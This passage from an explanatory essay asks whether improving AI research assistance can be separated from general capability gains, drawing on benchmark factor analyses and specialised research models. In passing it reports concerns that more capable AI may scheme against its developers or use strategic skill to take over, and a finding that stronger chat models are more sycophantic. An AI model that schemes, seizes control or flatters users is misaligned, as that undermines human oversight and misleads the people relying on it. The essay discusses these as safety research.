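The critics would reconsider if someone improved a narrow ability in a language model without relying on a more general mechanism that could be used elsewhere. Ought's early work on Elicit partly meets this test. Ought wanted GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to answer a researcher's question in one sentence from a paper's abstract. With only a few examples in the prompt, the model often gave irrelevant answers and sometimes made things up. Ought then fine-tuned it, or trained it further on examples of the task. The answers became clearer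 and more relevant, but at first the model made more things up. After several rounds with better data, Ought reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, a rate it still called unacceptable. Training on a research task therefore improved one part of that task and, for a while, made another part worse, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the premise in which all the skills improve together.

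But fine-tuning on good examples works for almost anything, so Ought's experience doesn't answer the worry about methods. Hardly any result could if every reusable method counts as a general mechanism. A fairer test is how much copying the method would help another developer beyond what it would have found on its own. By that standard, a new set of expert ratings for caffeine trials is fairly safe to publish, while a new way of training models on questions without checkable answers is not.

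Developers can limit the spread of methods by controlling who gets the data. Baig and colleagues share TASTE with AI safety researchers who apply for access. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, likewise offer their main dataset on request. Their index combines three benchmarks of the kind of argument used in philosophy and in thinking about the future of AI, where experiments can't settle much. These restrictions may slow outsiders down, but Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable general models in the world, took part in both projects.

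Defenders sometimes reply that a small safety group is unlikely to find anything useful that the big AI companies have missed, given how much those companies spend. This reply is hard to reconcile with their case for doing the work. If a small group can make real progress on conceptual reasoning, and conceptual reasoning helps AI development, then the companies have missed something useful. Defenders have to give up either the reply or the claim that the project will make much progress, and it is safer to give up the claim about progress.

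Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the much larger claim that AI will become superhuman in every field soon after AI research is automated. Many people expect this, but Reed argues that automating research and development is not enough. If he is right, even very strong gains in one kind of research could leave AI ordinary in other fields. That would weaken the premise that skills spread, though it would not reassure anyone whose main concern is the pace of AI research.

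### Proposals to improve research skills anyway

Several people who know this objection well still want to improve AI's research skills. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that AI could match humans at alignment research with "narrower" systems that have human-level abilities only in the relevant fields. They expected such systems to be easier to align than general-purpose ones. They argued that language models had already learned a lot about human values from their training and didn't pursue goals of their own, and that a system for alignment research wouldn't need unrestricted internet access.

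Alignment research draws on a broad range of fields, including programming, machine learning and careful argument. OpenAI's post also concedes that even the weakest model of real use to alignment researchers could be too dangerous unless it was well aligned. The post claims that narrower systems would suffice, which is a version of the skills claim, but it gives no reason to think that the methods used to build such systems would not also be used in general models.

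A year later, Leike described the overlap to Filan in more detail, dividing alignment research into engineering tasks, such as running experiments, and harder questions, such as which experiments to run. He expected the AI field to automate the engineering anyway, so he thought people who wanted to advance alignment in particular should work on automating the choice of experiments. Critics would say that choosing experiments well is just as useful for building more capable AI.

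Leike replied that even if the two kinds of research can't be separated, equal help would make a bigger difference to alignment, because far fewer people work on it than on making AI more capable. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 2,000 on capabilities, and AI adds the equivalent of 1,000 workers to each group. Alignment then has 11 times as much labour as before, and capabilities only 1.5 times as much. The weak point is the assumption of an equal split, since AI companies choose where to put their AI workers and have strong commercial reasons to put most of them on capabilities.

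In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike expects the automated alignment researcher to come from a series of small improvements to existing general models, rather than from the narrower system he described earlier. He reports little progress on hard tasks that lack a clear measure of success, even though his team spent a good part of 2025 on them. He suggests training on data aimed specifically at research taste if models need better judgement. This change favours the critics, because the most practical way to build a research assistant turned out to be improving a general model, but it doesn't show that a narrow one was impossible.

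*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, questions whether this route will help alignment research. It disputes the assumption that such research is limited by model capability and will therefore become more productive as models improve. If the paper is right, models may become more generally capable without providing the research benefits that are supposed to justify that progress.

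Greenblatt and Stastny accept more of the objection than OpenAI did in 2022. In a post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they consider a future in which people have to hand safety work over to AI in a hurry. They would rather hand it to AI that is only just capable enough, because they think more capable AI is more likely to scheme against its developers. They therefore want AI to become good at safety research sooner relative to its more dangerous abilities, which means improving its conceptual research, its foresight about safety problems, and its strategic decisions when feedback is poor. They acknowledge that some general acceleration might be unavoidable.

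They also give a reason to think general progress won't supply these abilities in time. Companies profit from AI that does well on tasks with quick feedback, especially AI development. This could lead to models that specialise in those tasks and remain poor at important safety work until they are extremely capable. If specialisation can happen by accident, developers might be able to produce a different kind on purpose.

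Greenblatt and Stastny's training methods, however, only work if skills transfer to some degree. They suggest training on tasks that are easy to score but draw on similar skills, such as forecasting and games with a lot of uncertainty. They would also run experiments to find which kinds of training help most with the ability they want. This plan requires skill at forecasting to spread to safety strategy, but not much further. Transfer is a matter of degree, so the plan isn't contradictory, but any evidence that skills spread easily makes the training more likely to work and harder to limit to the intended ability. They think improvements in particular capabilities might be quite specialised, but they don't expect this of improvements in wisdom or in forming accurate beliefs, which are closest to what critics mean by judgement.

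Wei Dai (2026), in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, wants AI to get better at high-level strategy for a different reason. A strategically competent AI might realise that it isn't yet good enough at alignment or philosophy to build its successors safely, and might help humans arrange a pause. Dai had previously hoped to improve AI's philosophical ability but came to think this might be too hard. Strategy presents some of the same difficulties, because there is little real-world feedback and training depends on human evaluation. But its aims are clearer, and it is continuous with smaller-scale strategy, which is easier to train.

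Because of that continuity, training an AI on small-scale strategy should also help it with business and war, which makes strategy easier to improve but harder to keep separate. Dai warns that the plan could backfire if the AI isn't aligned, since better strategy would make it easier for the AI to take over. In the comments, one reader expects strategic competence to largely track general capability, and another expects it to improve regardless because AI companies are already heading in that direction. If they are right, a special effort on strategy would make little difference, good or bad.

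### From the premises to the conclusion

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Surgery needs steady hands, but better lighting also improves surgery. Similarly, research assistance can need synthesis, judgement, planning and error-checking but still improve through something else, such as access to full papers instead of abstracts. Critics need the further premise that research assistance can't improve much except through these four skills.

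Without it, they can still defend a narrower conclusion, that nobody can improve the judgement-heavy part of research assistance on its own. Other improvements could still be large, but they may depend on that judgement too. In the caffeine review, a better search engine could find every important long-term study of coffee drinkers. The filter for randomised trials would then remove them all, unless the researcher or the model identified it as the wrong filter for the question.

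## Whether AI capability has a general factor, and where research tasks fall on it

AI models that score well on benchmarks of graduate science questions also tend to score well on coding, mathematics and reading long documents. Critics who expect better research skills to bring better skills everywhere can cite this pattern. Statisticians call the shared part of such scores a *general factor*. If AI models have one and research tasks depend heavily on it, it is more plausible that a better research assistant is simply a better general model.

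### How to find a general factor

The usual way to look for a general factor is *principal component analysis*. The analyst makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then standardises each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing by its standard deviation. This puts easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale. The analyst then finds the *first component*, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models when the squares of the weights add up to 1. If all the weights are positive and the component explains a large share of the total variance, it is a candidate for a general factor.

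Here is an example with invented scores and the standardised scores in brackets.

| Model (all scores invented) | Literature review | Coding | Contract analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 (−1.67) | 10 (−1.67) | 10 (−1.67) |
| Model A | 90 (1.00) | 70 (0.33) | 70 (0.33) |
| Model B | 70 (0.33) | 90 (1.00) | 70 (0.33) |
| Model C | 70 (0.33) | 70 (0.33) | 90 (1.00) |

Every column has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 30. The correlation between two columns is the average product of their standardised scores. For literature review and coding, this is

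(2.78 + 0.33 + 0.33 + 0.11) / 4 = 0.89

The other pairs of benchmarks have the same correlation, so all three benchmarks get equal weights, and a model's score on the first component is the sum of its standardised scores divided by √3. The old model scores −2.89, and models A, B and C score 0.96 each. These four scores have a variance of 2.78. The three standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 3, so the first component explains 2.78/3, or 93%, of it. In general, if *k* benchmarks all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component explains (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance.

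Whether the table shows a general factor depends heavily on which models are in it. Nearly all of the first component's 93% share of the variance comes from the old model being bad at everything. Models A, B and C are each best at a different task but score the same on the first component. Without the old model, the correlation between any two benchmarks is −0.5 and there is no general factor.

### Spearman's *g*

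The idea of a general factor comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who did well on one cognitive test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explained this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews this history before applying the same methods to AI. In human test scores, the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance. Independently built sets of tests yield versions of *g* that correlate above 0.95, and *g* is a good predictor of how people do in education and at work.

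Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is an ability or only a summary of test scores. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests would correlate even without a general ability if they drew on overlapping samples of many small mental processes. According to a later theory, mutualism, separate abilities help each other grow, as when reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier.

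If Spearman was right and AI models resemble people in this respect, the only way to make a model better at research is to raise the one general ability that all tasks depend on. If Thomson's theory is a better description, a developer could improve the processes that research uses most, and other tasks would benefit only to the extent that they use the same processes.

Krakauer explains that the analogy with human testing has limits. Unlike the people Spearman tested, AI models are built to improve on their predecessors. Developers also train them on largely the same web text and optimise for known benchmarks. Any of these practices would make scores rise together. Psychologists also spent decades assembling tests that cover the range of human abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* suggests that AI may need tests covering a different range, and gives this as one reason factor studies of AI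 disagree about the number of factors.

### What studies of AI models have found

By 2023, studies already disagreed about whether AI capability has a general factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one general factor, which explained about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

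*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) showed that a few dimensions were enough to describe the capabilities of about 100 public models. It also showed that simple benchmarks with no agent tasks could predict how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents. This supports the critics, since it suggests that even complex agent work follows from more basic abilities.

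Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and described each model with a single number. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 would score 89%.

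Ho and colleagues assumed a single number for capability for simplicity, so the evidence for a general factor is how well their formula fits the data, rather than the formula itself. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. But its errors had a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at fixing real software bugs and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

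Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the same pattern using principal component analysis. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and explained about half of the variance. The second component gave high scores to models that were good at agent tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. This component was only slightly larger than those that appear in random data of the same shape, but it is harder to dismiss because it matches Anthropic's well-known focus on coding agents.

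Several studies have used newer models or more complete data. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, then tested models on tasks from clinical psychology. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but 77% of the possible scores were missing. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, avoided missing scores by running every test themselves, which cost more than $300,000.

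| Study | Data behind the figure | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 42 models, 4 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 11 models, 7 benchmarks | 78% |
| Shi and colleagues | 8 models, 54 benchmarks, same harness | 74% |

These shares are higher than the 40–60% typical of human tests, but the comparison is unfair because the eight models, which range from small and cheap to the best available, differ much more in overall strength than a sample of schoolchildren does.

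Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested how many factors they needed for prediction by hiding half of each model's known scores and estimating them from the rest. Two factors worked best, with a typical error of 4.6 points. The first was general capability. The second had coding and long-context tests at one end and competition mathematics and agentic web search at the other. Long-context tests require a model to find or use details in a very long input. A literature review needs both this skill and agentic search, so on this evidence research assistance doesn't sit at either end. The second factor may partly reflect the age of the models and benchmarks, since the models that scored highest on it were mostly older Claude models and some of the benchmarks at the opposite end date from 2026.

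Shi and colleagues ran each of their eight models in two harnesses, one shared by all the models and one made by the model's developer. When they analysed all 16 combinations together, the first component's share of the variance fell from 74% to 67%. A second component explained 10% and completely separated the developers' harnesses from the shared one. Some of the variation in benchmark scores therefore comes from the software around the model, which fits the parts claim. However, the differences between models were about five times as large as those between harnesses.

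Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. This is weak evidence because the later group contains only four models. Krakauer also found that after removing the first component, the remaining correlations between five benchmarks were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and took this as a sign of specialised abilities. But when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, removing it forces the average to about −0.25 regardless of the models' abilities. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science questions, and school arithmetic with writing short programs.

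### The safetywashing test

A general factor also makes it possible to check whether a benchmark measures anything besides general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed such a test for AI safety benchmarks. They were concerned that companies could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, and their method has three steps:

1. Collect scores for many models on general capability benchmarks and on a safety benchmark.
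2. Use the first component of the capability benchmarks to give each model a capabilities score.
3. Correlate the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on the safety benchmark.

Ren and colleagues analyzed the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found that the first principal component explained 71% of the variance. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hardly distinct from them. They counted any correlation below 40% as low. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability.

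Two of these test skills close to those used in research, although Ren and colleagues included them because people use them to study how humans can supervise very capable AI. GPQA, which consists of difficult graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, had a correlation of 78%. QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages, had a correlation of 89%. By this measure, knowing science and reading carefully are about as general as any skill in the study.

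Other properties that matter in a research assistant did not improve as consistently with capability. Calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right, had a correlation of only 20% with accuracy. More capable chat models were more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer, a strong negative relationship between capability and resistance to sycophancy (−67%). Those models are now old, so the trend may have changed. For someone testing a favourite hypothesis, though, an assistant that agrees too readily can be worse than a less knowledgeable one that doesn't.

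How people score a property can determine the result. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's stated probabilities are, correlated with accuracy at 96%. Lower Brier scores are better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score also includes a term for remaining uncertainty, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. The more accurate model therefore gets a better score on a measure that people often use for calibration. A research benchmark that combines accuracy, citation quality and honesty about uncertainty in one score could hide the differences between these properties in the same way.

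Not every set of AI benchmarks has a general factor. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined 18 models' results on benchmarks of AI agent safety and two measures of capability. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, and the first component explained 49% of the variance. When the analysis used rankings instead of scores, the first component explained 41%, and a standard comparison with random data found no factor worth keeping. Measures of safe behaviour may correlate less with one another than measures of skill do. This is a reason to test a research assistant's habits, such as admitting uncertainty, separately from its abilities, such as finding the right paper.

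### Where research tasks fall

Applying Ren and colleagues' method to research benchmarks would show how closely research performance tracks general capability. The capabilities score would have to come from benchmarks without research tasks, since otherwise both scores would partly measure research. In the notation used earlier, the test would correlate P with G(M) across many models with the same scaffold and retrieval. If the correlation were high, a company advertising a better research score might only be reporting general progress.

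A low correlation between a research benchmark and general capability would be harder to interpret, because noise also lowers correlations. If half of the variance in the benchmark's scores is random, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71. TASTE, a benchmark of research judgement, has this problem. Models that lead general tests scored no better than chance on it, but each score has a large margin of error.

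No study seems to have run exactly this test on a broad set of research benchmarks. Shi and colleagues came closest by measuring how well scores on other benchmarks predict each benchmark in their collection. They hid half of each system's scores and estimated them from the rest. The typical error was 6.3 points, compared with 11.7 for guessing each benchmark's average. These were the three benchmarks that were hardest to predict:

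| Benchmark | What it tests | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchCodeBench | Writing missing pieces of code from machine-learning papers | 22 points |
| FinanceAgent | Answering research questions from company filings | 20 points |
| LAB-Bench | Answering questions about figures in biology | 17 points |

All three are kinds of research, which supports the defenders' case. General scores poorly predicted how well a system could turn a machine-learning paper into code, one of the abilities most relevant to the effects claim. But the same collection included tests of gathering facts from the web, combining information from several sources and analysing biological data, and none of these was among the eight hardest to predict. So research tasks as a group aren't unusually hard to predict from general scores.

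The errors also have explanations other than a separate research skill. They came from only eight models, and there is more room for error on a benchmark where scores vary widely than on one where they are all about the same. Some failures on LAB-Bench came from how the agents behaved, and a model could fail this way even if it had all the knowledge it needed. GPT-5.4 sometimes gave up on difficult questions, and Gemini sometimes replaced a right answer with conflicting information it found online. This collection also used only LAB-Bench's questions about figures, so a model with poor vision would do badly even if it understood the biology.

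### From correlation to inseparability

Research and general scores could rise together even if separate abilities lie behind them, so the correlation doesn't show that nobody can improve one without the other. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look roughly the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are independent and each takes separate work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do everything.

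Similarly, hospital quality and road quality correlate across countries because rich countries can spend more on both. But building roads doesn't improve hospitals, and a government could spend the money on only one.

Computing power has a similar role in AI. A developer with a large budget can afford more of everything that improves a model. Among models with only pre-training, Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 96.5% between the computing power used in training and the capabilities score. Among chat models, scores on QuALITY correlated slightly more with computing power than with the capabilities score.

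In one respect, the comparison with government spending makes the defenders' case look stronger than it is. A government has to divide its money between roads and hospitals, but a developer who spends more on pre-training gets better scores on almost everything from the same training run. The correlation doesn't show, however, what happens when a developer spends the money on something narrower, such as post-training on expert literature reviews. Post-training may loosen the connection between skills. In Ren and colleagues' data, the first component explained 78% of the variance in models with only pre-training and 71% in chat models, though the difference is small and the two groups contained different models.

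Release dates also help explain why benchmark scores correlate. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that correlations tend to be higher when benchmarks cover a wide range of release dates, because newer models beat much older ones on almost any test. Krakauer estimated each benchmark's trend over time and analysed only how far models were above or below it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates explain some of the general factor but far from all of it. Models released in the same month can still differ a lot in size and budget.

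Better evidence for the deep world would be a correlation with a test that developers had no reason to train for. Epoch AI suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked into training data. Haznitrama and colleagues' tests are fairly close to this. In one, adapted from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a model has to work out a hidden rule for matching cards and notice when it changes. Scores on their tests correlated positively with standard benchmarks, even though developers probably have little commercial reason to train for card sorting. But these are famous psychological tests, so descriptions of them are probably common in web text, and outsiders can't check what else was in the models' training data.

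Epoch AI counts Claude's capability profile as modest evidence for the contingent world, in which improving one capability need not improve the others. Anthropic worked hard on coding agents, but its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers also invest heavily in specialised training data, which would be odd if any improvement helped with everything. Epoch AI acknowledges, however, that specialised training could still have large general benefits.

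Current models have uneven abilities, but a weakness that every model shares doesn't count against a general factor. A general factor is about how models rank against each other, and a shared weakness leaves the ranking the same. In another of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, a model has to search for tokens hidden in boxes without wasting moves. GPT-5 scored 0.63 in an image-only version and 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text. Most of the models they tested were similarly weaker with images. OpenAI's very different success rates on different kinds of research task are compatible with a general factor for the same reason.

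Different models are best at different things, as with Claude in coding and Gemini in vision, but the differences are fairly small. Shi and colleagues found that stronger models usually did better on many benchmarks rather than dominating a niche. On present evidence, someone choosing between two general models for research can expect the stronger one to be better at most of the work, though only testing on the particular task will reveal the exceptions.

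Factor studies compare models that differ in many ways at once, but someone deciding whether to train a research model needs to compare the same model before and after a change, as the differential ratio does. To find out whether research training also improves general ability, a developer would have to train a model on research tasks alone and then test it on unrelated ones.

Factor studies also leave out most of the systems that could prove the critics wrong. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos required at least 15. A program that predicts protein structures can't be scored on a coding test, so it doesn't appear in the data. Specialised models that can be scored may still look weak. Epoch AI warns that its own capability index can give a low score to a model that is excellent in its field.

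## Systems trained for research alone

Programs that predict protein structures are among the clearest cases of AI that excels at a scientific task and can do nothing else. AlphaFold is the best known. Small language models trained for literature research are a harder case, because they can attempt any task described in words.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. Biologists previously had to work out most structures by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at protein crystals, which could take months or years. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published predicted structures for more than 200 million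 proteins. AlphaFold's creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat scientific productivity as the product of four terms:

ω = α · β · γ · δ

The terms stand for productivity in generating questions, ideas, designs and tests. The paper gives AlphaFold as an example of a strong design aid. In this formula, a tool that doubles γ doubles ω even if it does nothing for the other three stages. This probably overstates the benefit, since the paper also warns that experiments and clinical trials may limit total output however good the designs are.

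A biologist who wants a drug against a parasite can use AlphaFold to look for places where a molecule might attach to one of the parasite's proteins. The biologist still has to choose which protein to target, find out whether humans have a similar one, and plan the experiment. AlphaFold is an instrument, like a microscope, rather than an assistant that plans or judges. It confirms the skills claim if the research tasks consist of predicting structures, and it shows that AI can transform a field without any skill at synthesis or planning. Critics can accept this because their objection is about assistants.

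### DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch

A literature assistant has to understand questions in ordinary language, so it can't be as narrow as AlphaFold. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried to build one by training a model with only 8 billion weights to write long answers with citations. They started from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a general model. They trained it to imitate about 16,000 runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5 answered research questions with search tools, then used reinforcement learning on roughly 9,000 questions that call for long answers.

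Such questions have no answer key, so another language model graded each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that question:

score = (w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + …) / (sum of the positive weights)

J is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the answer meets the criterion, and criteria for faults have negative weights. During training, a model compared several new answers to the same question and wrote further criteria. For example, if DR Tulu began copying passages word for word to improve its citation score, a new criterion could penalise the copying. The training program kept the criteria on which the answers differed most, since a criterion that every answer meets gives DR Tulu nothing to learn from.

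Shao and colleagues tested the result on four benchmarks of long research answers, covering scientific literature, health and general topics.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with its own search | 65.8 |
| DR Tulu | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 64.9 |
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 53.9 |
| GPT-5 with DR Tulu's search tools | 51.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's search tools | 31.9 |

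One-point differences in score mean little because some of the commercial systems' scores come from samples of 100 questions. The difference in cost is much clearer. DR Tulu cost about 0.2 cents per question on the scientific literature benchmark, while OpenAI Deep Research cost about $1.80. DR Tulu also beat GPT-5 by 14 points when both used the same search tools, but GPT-5 had not been trained with those tools and did much better with its own.

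GPT-5 did better than DR Tulu on harder searches. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked research agents to identify a paper from clues about its details, its figures and the references it shares with other papers. GPT-5 found the right paper for 57% of the questions in computer science and 79% in healthcare, compared with 36% and 58% for DR Tulu. DR Tulu did better than Google's Gemini 2.5 models in every field. An answer counted as correct if the paper appeared anywhere in its text or citations. This favoured DR Tulu, which cited 37 papers per answer on average, compared with about 7 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also wrote better-structured searches, while DR Tulu's were often strings of keywords. In Shao and colleagues' own test on disease-causing gene variants, systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro recovered more of the facts that experts wanted, although DR Tulu was competitive on the quality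 of its evidence. DR Tulu therefore seems to come closer to GPT-5 in writing well-supported reports than in solving difficult problems.

Alibaba built Tongyi DeepResearch to find information over many steps. The model has 30.5 billion weights but uses only 3.3 billion for each token. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), its developers started from a general Qwen3 model and trained it on a large amount of synthetic text showing agents planning, reasoning and making decisions. They then trained it to imitate good research runs, and finally used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model scored 32.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while OpenAI's o3, a large model from the same year, scored 24.9. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are difficult to find online, o3 led by 49.7 to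 43.4.

Tongyi DeepResearch did much worse than DR Tulu on long reports, partly because it had learned to give short answers and didn't cite its sources. Training for one kind of research task therefore doesn't guarantee skill at a closely related one.

### The general models underneath

Both specialists inherited their language, scientific knowledge and basic reasoning from a general model, so "trained for research alone" describes only the last part of their training. DR Tulu also depended on GPT-5 for the runs it imitated and on versions of GPT-4.1 for its rubrics and grades. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning remained when Shao and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-8B for both the rubrics and the grades, with 1,000 steps adding 4.4 points instead of 5.7.

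Defenders of the separation can still say that a narrow final stage of training turned an ordinary small model into a very good research assistant. DR Tulu scored 33.7 points higher than the model it started from when both used the same search tools. Building it relied on earlier general progress but didn't require a more capable general model than those that already existed.

Calculating the differential ratio also requires the gain on unrelated tasks, which neither project measured cleanly. DR Tulu improved from 47.5 to 61.3 on questions with short answers, but these were also search tasks. Tongyi DeepResearch did much better than its base model on competition mathematics, but it had web search and a Python interpreter while the base model had no tools, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the tools.

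Both teams tried to keep their systems from becoming too narrow. Alibaba's developers mixed some general text into the early training, and Shao and colleagues included short questions in the examples their model learned to imitate. Removing those questions hardly affected the model's long reports but made its short answers worse.

### Research training and unrelated tasks

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on answering questions with a search engine, then tested it in four other environments.

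| Task | Before | After search training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Shopping on a simulated website | 28.6 | 47.1 |
| Carrying out instructions in a grid world | 67.0 | 80.3 |
| Crafting items in a text version of Minecraft | 33.6 | 35.3 |
| Household tasks in a text simulation | 26.6 | 16.8 |

The model gained 14.9 points on search and an average of 5.9 on the other tasks, a differential ratio of about 2.5. For a 3-billion-weight model, the ratio was about 3.9. Among the other tasks, shopping improved more than search did, perhaps because it also involves typing queries and choosing among results, while performance on household tasks fell.

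Training on shopping, by contrast, raised the 7-billion-weight model's search score by only 2 points. Transfer between two benchmarks depends on which task the model was trained on, while their correlation is the same in both directions. This is another reason a general factor can't show what a particular kind of training will do.

Other research-trained models have improved in areas they were not trained on. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) describes a model trained to find evidence in an agent's stored records. Its accuracy on questions about computer code rose from 54% to 76%, although the training included no code questions. These questions still required much the same work as the training, which was finding relevant passages in a long record.

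MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, is less like search. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reports that an untrained system scored 93.0% on it, while versions trained on search by two methods scored 94.0% and 94.7%. The gains are small, and part of them may come from better coordination between the system's parts, since it consists of a planner that passes jobs to workers with search and programming tools.

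Tencent trained a small version of its Hunyuan3 model only on search. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) reports that the model's search performance rose steadily, but its scores fell on most general benchmarks, especially in mathematics, science and logic. A simple version of the critics' argument predicts instead that learning to plan searches and weigh evidence would improve all three.

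### From logic puzzles to mathematics

The best evidence that reasoning skills transfer from one kind of problem to another comes from a model that is not a research tool. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model further training on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics. They then tested it on very hard competition problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was right.

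| Stage | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 16% |
| After imitating solutions to puzzles | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles | 29% |
| With an added reward for unusual correct solutions (in place of the ordinary version) | 36% |

They also classified the steps in the model's written reasoning. Before the puzzle training, the model checked its work an average of 0.1 times per mathematics problem and almost never proposed a hypothesis or backtracked. After imitating the puzzle solutions, it averaged 4 checks and 2 hypotheses per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning then produced longer chains of calculating and checking but cut hypotheses to 0.6 per problem. The reward for unusual solutions largely restored the number of hypotheses.

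Some of the first 7 points may have come from the teacher. A DeepSeek reasoning model that is also good at mathematics wrote the puzzle solutions, so the student could have picked up its general habits. The later gains are harder to explain this way, because the reward came from a program that checked the puzzles. The student had also learned a lot of mathematics in its earlier training, so it probably learned from the puzzles how to use this knowledge better.

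Most results from training on puzzles are less dramatic. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), training on six of seven puzzle games raised the average mathematics score, but only from 44.5% to 46.8% at most. Training on the seventh, zebra puzzles, lowered it slightly. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars helped with mathematics but hurt coding, and that training on code hurt mathematics.

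### Why the same training can help and hurt

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two general models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They tested both on 18 benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | Qwen, before → after | Gemma, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
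| Programming | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Using tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

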